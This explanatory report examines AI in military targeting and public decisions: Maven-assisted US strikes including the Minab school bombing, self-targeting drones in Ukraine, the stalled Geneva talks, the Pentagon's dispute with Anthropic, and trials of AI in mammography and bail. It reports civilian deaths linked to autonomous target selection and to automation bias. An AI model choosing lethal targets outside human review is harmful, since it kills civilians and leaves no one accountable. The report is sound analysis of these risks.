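An attack in Syria in October 2019 shows much more clearly what the software can add. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha, and most of their surveillance was trained on the compound. According to Manson's book, which first revealed Maven's part in the raid, the system's image recognition detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

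Barakat, a farm labourer, says he was in the vehicle with two friends, going home from work at an olive press. Helicopter fire tore off his right arm and killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. Shabibi writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) that the military opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results.

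If Manson's account is right, the software's role in the attack is easier to establish than in most of the cases from Gaza. Nobody had seen the vehicle, so without the software there would probably have been no attack. The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but the people who decided that it was a threat had very little time and no reason to expect olive pickers. A tool that detects more objects gives soldiers more objects to judge, and if they judge badly, more accurate detection can mean more civilian deaths.

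### "No way of knowing"

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. His brother, a nurse, had to identify the remains.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's image recognition had helped find the night's targets. The Pentagon accepted in a later review that the strikes had killed one civilian, and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence in January 2025. His brother says the family received no compensation from the US military. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) connected the two admissions. If both were correct, the United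 States had for the first time accepted responsibility for a civilian death in a strike that used AI.

A military spokesperson first told Airwars that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. The second statement undermines the first, because investigators who could not tell which strikes used AI could not have ruled it out in this one.

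Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, which are meant to establish whether a strike hurt civilians. None of them covers the technology used to choose the target. The military could record AI's role by using the standard notice that Whitworth's agency already attaches to AI-generated intelligence reports. If that notice stayed with the information until it reached the strike file, investigators would at least know which cases to examine.

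They would still need to know what the software contributed. Maven may have correctly picked out the car as a legitimate target, in which case the mistake was failing to notice the student beside it. It may also have misidentified an ordinary car, or played no part. Al-Rawi's death is a documented harm because the military admits it, but nobody outside the military can attribute it to AI, and the military says it can't either.

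The same gap hinders any statistical analysis. Shabibi concludes that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible". The gap is also a problem for defenders of the technology. To show that Maven makes strikes safer, the military would need records of which strikes used it.

### How a school stayed on a target list

The war with Iran began on Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day. Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a southern city near the Strait of Hormuz, heard about the bombing of Tehran and phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. Some children were still waiting when at least one American missile hit the building.

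Reporters have since traced the mistake back more than ten years. Most of their sources are officials speaking anonymously, who may have talked to several outlets, but the accounts agree on the main steps:

1. The building was once part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian military force. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence divided the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. A playground and sports markings also appeared years before the attack.
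2. The main American targeting database continued to list the building as a Guard facility.
3. As early as seven years before the attack, one analyst identified it as a school. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that the discovery never reached the people who develop targets. The note was in a separate tool that did not share data with the main database.
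4. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the office that updated them, said that staff knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the office, and the updating stopped.
5. Officers at Central Command worked out the coordinates for the strike from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Middle East Eye.
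6. The platform for developing targets warned its users to check old intelligence again. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed these warnings for "expediency", as The New Arab relates in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
7. Reviewers normally look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours. Albergotti's sources say that anyone who noticed something odd would have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anybody did.

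Any one of several people could have stopped the strike. A current satellite image would have shown the playground, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But a reviewer who saw only the database entry and a recent picture of buildings inside a walled compound had little reason to be suspicious.

### Counting the dead

Airwars has the best count of the victims of the Minab strike, having spent months identifying them from public sources. It named 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or under and 26 school staff. Five were parents, each of whom also lost at least one child. Airwars estimates that the strike killed 157 to 168 people and injured another 95 to 111.

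The other figures are mostly close to this. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 156 dead, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Iranian state media settled on 168, a number the national football team wore on its jackets at the World Cup. Some reports present this as 168 children plus 14 teachers, a total well above Airwars' upper limit. Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave a figure of at least 175, which dates from the first two weeks, when Iran had shut down the internet and outsiders could not visit the site. These differences do not affect the question of who was responsible.

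### Were humans or AI to blame?

On 18 March Albergotti reported for the news site Semafor that people were to blame for the strike on the school, though many critics had assumed in the days after it that AI had chosen the school. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said the Guard complex would have been a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance from lists compiled over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. On this account, analysts overlooked changes in satellite images or failed to record them, and AI could have prevented the disaster by comparing the images or searching the web.

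Six months later, Bloomberg described the findings of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report, in which officials familiar with the inquiry named four failures: outdated intelligence, an incorrect classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus agrees that AI helped with the targeting but believes that a human made the final decision.

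The two reports conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both start with a false database entry that people had failed to correct. Semafor's sources treated that as the whole explanation, while the inquiry apparently also asked why nobody caught the error afterwards. If Maven drew on the false entry and recommended the site as a target, officers may have taken the recommendation as a sign that someone had checked it. This would be automation bias, which could happen even if the software worked as designed.

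If CNN's sources are right, software also produced warnings that the intelligence was old, and officials ignored them. This complicates the charge of relying too much on software. Better software will not necessarily stop people from using its recommendations to go faster while bypassing its warnings.

It is also uncertain whether the strike would have happened without Maven. A Guard base 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz would have interested any planner, and the military has made similar mistakes without AI. In 1999 it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, partly because its databases did not show where the embassy had moved. In 2015, before Maven existed, an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people (Crootof, 2026). These cases don't show how often people make such errors without AI, and the US military has never published an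 error rate for its targeting from before or after Maven.

There is good evidence that the human failure to update the database was a cause. The evidence that Maven contributed is much stronger than it was in March, when the OECD was already reporting this as fact in its incident monitor, but it still depends on press accounts of an unpublished inquiry. To settle the matter, the Pentagon would have to publish what Maven displayed about the site, which warnings appeared, who dismissed them and how long the review took.

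### A thousand targets in a day

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. The White House put the American total at over 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is an average of about 340 a day. Admiral Charles Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI could help his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. In Defense One's interpretation of the Minab strike, Maven lets the targeting process run faster than humans can validate the steps.

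Speed does more damage than one might expect, because the number of reviewers does not grow with the number of targets. Suppose that 1 in 200 entries on a target list is dangerously out of date, that the staff can properly recheck 200 targets a day and that a proper check catches nine errors in ten. (All three numbers are invented.)

| Targets struck in a day | Properly rechecked | Mistaken strikes expected |
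|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 200 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 4.1 |

Five times as many targets lead to 41 times as many expected mistaken strikes. Most of the increase comes from the 800 targets that nobody had time to recheck. If the staff could recheck all 1,000, the expected number of mistaken strikes would be 0.5.

If the Minab compound had been on a list for years, as Semafor reported, planners had more time than this to check it. The American military could also have rechecked the first day's targets. At two hours each, 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or about two 12-hour days for 84 analysts. The military has thousands of analysts and chose the date of the attack, so the compressed timeline was at least partly its own decision, unlike the pressure on Israeli officers in the first days after the Hamas attack.

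The military argues that speed lets American forces act before the enemy can react. This is a strong argument for striking air defences and mobile missile launchers, since a launcher may be gone within the hour, but it hardly applies to a building that had stood in the same place for over a decade. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers.

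### The UN mission's findings

In September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The mission, made up of independent experts appointed under the UN Human Rights Council, also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, including the mass killing of protesters, so it is hard to argue that the mission favors Tehran.

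The experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not destroyed by an errant missile or by damage from the attack on the base next door, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They found that the military meant to hit that building but had not done enough to learn what it was. Some headlines misreported this as a finding that the United States had set out to bomb a school. The experts named the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack and described the state of mind as "recklessness", "beyond mere negligence", in passages quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*.

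Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. The bypassed warnings would be important evidence, because someone who dismisses an alert about old intelligence can hardly claim not to have known of the risk. The legal duty to verify a target is the same whether a person or a program proposed it.

The report is not binding. A White House spokesperson dismissed the Human Rights Council as a source of "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Trump first blamed Iran for the attack and months later said, "I don't think it was us", but added that he had not read the Pentagon's report. By 11 March, the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry had attributed the strike to an American targeting error. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details within a month,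 but it had still not published its Minab inquiry in late October.

### More AI as the remedy

The military's response to Minab includes more AI. Investigators found two central failures, the analyst's missed note and systems that did not share data. The Decoder reports that AI is supposed to close such gaps.

A program could compare old and new images of every site on the target list and flag any that had gained a wall, a gate or a playground. It could also search public records for schools and clinics, and unlike the reviewers, it could do this for all 1,000 targets. Even a fairly inaccurate program would be useful, because a false alarm would only take up some of an analyst's time.

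But such a program would have added a third warning about the site, after the analyst's note and the platform's alerts. It would help only if its warning blocked the strike until a named person had looked at current evidence and cleared the target. Commanders in a hurry would dislike that rule, and they could switch it off. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may already move faster than humans can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

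Since 2022, a Pentagon office has had the job of overseeing the responsible use of AI. In February 2026, the month of the Minab strike, the office had filled three of its ten posts, according to a government audit reported in Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

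## Drones that choose their own targets in Ukraine

Officers who use Maven have to approve each target, even if they look at it only briefly. In the war in Ukraine, both armies have launched drones that pick a target after losing contact with their operators. Two of these attacks reportedly killed people. Ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two Russian soldiers in a test near Bakhmut in 2024, and a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The evidence for both attacks comes mainly from Ukrainians and is much stronger for the second.

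### Why jamming favours autonomy

Most attack drones depend on a radio link, which carries video to a pilot and steering commands back. A jammer blocks the link with radio noise, and the pilot loses control of the drone, often in the last seconds before impact. Both armies jam heavily, so a drone that can finish an attack without the link is much more valuable to them. Engineers have reduced the need for the link in steps.

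| Type of drone | Who picks the target | Last chance for a person to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted throughout | The pilot | Just before impact, if the link holds |
| Locks on in the final stage | The pilot, after which software follows the target | When the link fails |
| Self-targeting | Software, from the kinds of object it can recognise | Launch |

Drones that lock on to a target are already common. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) reported in January that both armies were using drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack alone. A pilot has already chosen the tank or trench, so these drones are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense. Drones that choose their own targets are, and one person can launch many of them, whereas a pilot normally flies one drone.

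Lavender and Maven propose targets to officers, and an army can order those officers to spend longer checking each one. A drone with no link to an operator can't send back its chosen target for review, so any checking has to happen before launch, when nobody knows exactly what the drone will find.

### Libya and Bakhmut

The earliest suspected killing by an autonomous drone, still unconfirmed, was in Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with the Libyan government had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters, and that these drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone in this mode, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to approve each attack.

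The Bakhmut test became public in June 2026, when the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described it to *New Scientist*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the Ukrainians sent ten quadcopters to the front line in a mode that made them search for and attack targets. The drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

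Nobody watched the attack, so the deaths are inferred from what the second group of drones filmed. On an active front, artillery or an ordinary drone could have killed the same soldiers. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy, so he has a reason to advertise what the drones can do. But those rules forbid fully autonomous targeting of people at the final stage, which makes the story awkward for Ukraine and gave him some reason to keep quiet. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) qualifies its assessment with "if true".

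Hitting two soldiers and a truck with ten drones is not an impressive result. One academic told *New Scientist* that the test must have shown that keeping humans involved works better militarily, since the test was apparently never repeated. But Ukraine's rules could equally explain that, and officials at the same press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says the country has since begun testing self-targeting systems in Russian-occupied Crimea. Those tests have caused no reported deaths.

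### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft that looks like a large model plane. Its operators sent it towards a particular petrol station, where its software was supposed to pick the final target by recognising objects such as propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

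On 24 August, *The New York Times* published the evidence from Ukrainian air defence officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. The evidence has three main parts.

First, the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the half-dozen in the group transmitted a signal. This makes it very unlikely that a pilot was controlling them, but it doesn't show that software chose the target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no such antenna either.

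The second is the Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American chip company Nvidia makes for robots and image recognition. It costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs and said that it does not sell the computers in Russia but cannot track what resellers do with them. The computer alone is also weak evidence of autonomous targeting, because it can be used just to steer a drone, by comparing the ground below with stored images. Ukrainian intelligence has also found one in a Russian cruise missile.

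The third part, the contents of the computer, is the most convincing. The Russians had not encrypted the data, so the investigators could read the code and view the stored images of the terrain. They said the code showed which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting had killed civilians. The deaths are documented, but some doubts remain about the drone. All the investigators were from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. They showed the American reporters two similar drones that had failed to explode, but the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an exiled Russian news site. Summaries of the article also differ on which drones' computers the investigators read. Meduza and Tom's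 Hardware say they read one from the attack itself, while The Insider mentions only computers from other drones.

It is also unclear whether the software had selected a target before the drone hit the wall. If the drone was still following its stored map, the navigation failed, and a drone with fixed coordinates and no target recognition might have hit the same wall. A pilot with a working video link would probably have seen the building, but if the link had been jammed, a piloted drone might have come down elsewhere in the city and killed other people.

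There is good evidence that the drone was flying without a pilot, and fairly good evidence that it was built to choose its own target. The evidence that such a choice killed these three people is much weaker. The operators' decision to send explosives to a petrol station in a city mattered at least as much as any choice the drone made.

### Who is responsible?

If a soldier shoots a civilian, a court can ask whom the soldier meant to kill. The Russian operators may not have known that Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii existed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". The International Criminal Court can normally convict people only if they meant to cause a result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander whose drone kills someone unforeseeably, out of sight,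 would probably meet neither test. Lawyers and philosophers call this the responsibility gap.

If jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, nobody can correct the drone, and nobody may be able to establish afterwards what its camera saw. The diplomats' latest draft rules cover human control before and during an attack, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once the link is lost, only decisions made before launch matter. The draft also assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the systems.

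Others argue that the person who launches a weapon remains responsible for it. The American law professor Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, because a human decides to use them and must take precautions first. Courts have dealt with similar problems. In 1995 Croatian Serb forces fired cluster rockets at Zagreb. The rockets were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, so the men who fired them did not choose their victims either. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia still convicted the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić, treating the use of such a weapon in a city as an attack on civilians.

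The Zaporizhzhia strike fits this view better than the critics suggest. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime whether or not the attacker had a particular victim in mind. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over attacks on Ukraine's power grid, without having to show that they had chosen who would die. Russia might argue that the station supplied the army, but that argument would be about the target the operators chose, and it would be the same if a pilot had flown the drone.

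The unencrypted computer also gave investigators an unusually clear record of what the drone's makers wanted it to attack. By contrast, the US military said it had no way of knowing whether AI was involved in the American strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq. The Russians could deny investigators such a record by encrypting the next drone's computer.

The accountability gap is more serious when the original order was lawful. Suppose a commander sends a drone to an area that, as far as anyone knows, contains only enemy vehicles, and it kills the people in an ambulance that has just driven in. If a pilot had made this mistake, investigators could ask what the pilot saw and whether a reasonable person would have fired. With the drone, they can ask only whether the commander should have launched it. The answer may well be yes, in which case nobody has committed a crime.

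Accidents in war have always produced such cases, for instance when a missile's steering fails, but the cases would become more common if armies launched thousands of self-targeting drones. A state is already responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual can be convicted, so it could owe compensation for the ambulance. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty that strengthens the duties of states and makes the manufacturers liable. That seems better than stretching the definition of intent to cover people who had none, but Russia would be unlikely to pay under either system.

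### Could autonomy spare civilians?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. He reasons that a machine feels no fear or anger and, because its survival matters less, can hold fire until the target is confirmed. The United States also argued for the technology's humanitarian benefits in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks.

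In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone pilots around Kherson had deliberately attacked civilians, and it called the killings crimes against humanity. The pilots could see their victims on video. Human control does not protect civilians from a pilot who wants to kill them. A drone that recognises only propane tanks would not chase a cyclist down a road, but commanders who order pilots to hunt civilians could also commission software that does it.

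The claim that machines would do better has no comparable support. Nobody has published figures on civilian deaths per attack for piloted and self-targeting drones. One test at the front and one crash in a city are far too few for a comparison. A one-way attack drone also has little time to hold fire.

Where an army uses the drones may matter more than how accurate they are. Suppose the software treats 95% of the soldiers it sees as targets, along with 2% of the civilians. (Both figures are invented.)

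| | Empty farmland at the front | City district |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers present | 50 | 5 |
| Civilians present | 2 | 1,000 |
| Soldiers the software would attack | 47.5 | 4.75 |
| Civilians the software would attack | 0.04 | 20 |
| Civilian share of its targets | 0.1% | 81% |

The same drone is fairly discriminating in one place and appalling in the other because the share of its targets who are soldiers depends on how many of the people there are soldiers, just as the share of fraud flags that are correct depends on how common fraud is. This supports Schmitt's view to some extent, because a commander who knows roughly who is in an area can foresee much of the risk and decide not to launch.

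### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In November 2026 the members met in Geneva for a review conference, where supporters of a new treaty hoped to start formal negotiations.

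Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to Jurist. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which watches over the laws of war, also wants binding rules. Its legal expert Laurent Gisel told 404 Media that the aim was to prohibit some kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict others (Gault, *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, 2026).

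Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. In September, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer.

Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty and followed the drafting closely, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that the text became weaker almost every time it changed.

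| When | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
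| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Under the final wording, a group of government experts is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The year 2028 is now the end of the drafting period rather than a deadline for a treaty. The states will wait until the instrument is drafted to decide whether it should be binding. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept any negotiations.

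The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". That description is generous but has some basis, since the experts' previous mandate was only to formulate "elements" of an instrument. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk.

Removing the word "negotiate" from the mandate may have mattered less than the reaction suggests. Even with the original mandate, Russia or the United States could have blocked the finished treaty in 2028, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it. Supporters could instead write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither Russia nor the United States joined those treaties, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left the one on landmines because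 they fear an invasion. A treaty without the main military powers would not have stopped the drone in Zaporizhzhia, though it might still discourage some manufacturers and buyers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the United States, the most direct attempt to limit autonomous weapons has come from a supplier, Anthropic. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under terms that restricted its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That September, the Pentagon asked to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those two.

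According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company's stated reasons are that Claude is not safe for lethal autonomous warfare and that the law on mass surveillance is out of date. The objection about weapons is therefore about Claude's reliability, and a better model might remove it.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to accept, but it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Central Command still used Claude in the war with Iran, which began the next day. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Croxton notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) that companies with suspected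 ties to hostile governments more often receive this label.

The Pentagon's reasons also concern reliability, but that of the company rather than the model. Besides the refusal, it cited Anthropic's ability to change Claude's safeguards and underlying model. It also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. An official wrote that the episode raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and says it cannot alter Claude or shut it down once it is running on classified systems.

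A military has good reason not to depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's answer about shutdowns addresses only part of this concern, because the Pentagon will want newer models and Anthropic trains each one. The concern would also justify buying from another supplier, but the designation goes further by also keeping contractors from using Claude in the Pentagon's systems.

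Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco set aside one designation and found that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, under a broader law, by two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the legal definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that the company's intentions were noble, but found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

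Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for sabotage and deception, not for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Neither ruling settles the original disagreement, which was over whether Claude could safely control a weapon. No public evidence shows that anyone has used it to do so, so the harm Anthropic wants to prevent is still speculative. Anthropic's limit also would not have prevented the attacks near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia. A drone needs only a small image recognition program and a cheap computer to look for propane tanks, and a supplier's terms of use are unlikely to stop an army at war from getting them.

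On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

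## Controlled tests of decisions made with AI

Nobody can test whether a pilot would have avoided the crash in Zaporizhzhia, and most of the other cases also lack a human baseline. A randomised trial provides one by assigning cases at random to people working with or without the software. The two groups are then alike on average in every other way, so a large difference in results must come from the software. Researchers have run such trials in breast screening and bail hearings. In laboratories, they have also tested how people behave when they hand a task to a machine or check its work.

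### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a radiologist still read every scan, and the software helped them spot suspicious areas. The only decision the software took over was whether a second radiologist should also read the scan. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

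| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI helped find more cancers without causing more false alarms (about 800 in each group). An earlier analysis, cited in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), found that AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

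The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more cancers being missed at screening and then found before the next one. It did not, and the rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI. Chance could explain that difference, since the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher.

These rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while about 82 and 93 surfaced later. So the AI group had nearly 80 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have made the woman ill, in which case finding them was harmful even though it counts as a success in the trial. This is less of a worry because the improvement appeared for invasive cancers and not for the earliest, non-invasive kind. The results cover cancers found and missed, so they don't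 show whether using AI saved lives.

### Risk scores at bail hearings

The Public Safety Assessment is an American scoring system that predicts whether an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime if released before trial. It adds up points for nine facts about the person's age and criminal record, and uses no machine learning. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the officials who run bail hearings saw the score and a recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. They decided whether each person could leave with only a signature or had to deposit cash first.

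Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that showing officials a risk score changed their decisions but not what happened afterwards. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% were released on a signature when officials saw the score, compared with 58% when they did not. Across all risk levels, 28% of people whose scores were shown were involved in new criminal activity before their case ended, compared with 27% of those whose scores were not. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly either.

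The researchers suggest two reasons. The score separated risky people from safe ones poorly, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If the second is right, the trial was very unlikely to detect an effect. Moving 13 people in every 100 from a signature to cash bail would stop fewer than one person in 100 from offending (0.13 × 0.05 = 0.65%). With the 1,891 cases in the interim data, chance alone can produce a gap of about four percentage points.

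An analysis of those interim data, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), shows that agreement rates can overstate how much judges defer to software. Judges who saw the recommendation decided in line with it 75.5% of the time, but judges who had not seen it made the same decision as the software in 70% of cases. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by less than six percentage points.

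When the judges' decisions differed from the score's recommendations, the recommendations were usually harsher. Following them automatically would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well anyway. A language model also did worse than the judges. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reported hints in early data that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men. The later analysis found no significant effect on accuracy for either sex.

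### Judges who overrule the score

Judges do not set a high standard for AI to match in bail decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of this research, describes a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine learning model on past bail cases. Courts learn how defendants behave only if they release them, so the researchers used the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done. Judges released people with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as people with a 48% risk. In simulations, the model's choices cut misconduct by up to 24.7%, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it treated similar cases more consistently.

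This is compatible with the Wisconsin result. Kleinberg's model was more flexible than a nine-item score, and the simulation assumed that courts would follow it, although real judges often don't.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score, and to give a reason if they refused to release a low- or moderate-risk defendant without cash bail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that, among defendants with moderate scores, judges overruled the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Human discretion can therefore reintroduce a bias that the score was meant to remove.

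The effect wore off even faster in a large Texas county. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) report in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* that detention before trial fell by 8.5% when the county abruptly introduced risk scores, but the drop did not last beyond two months. The influence of a sentencing score in Virginia also declined over time.

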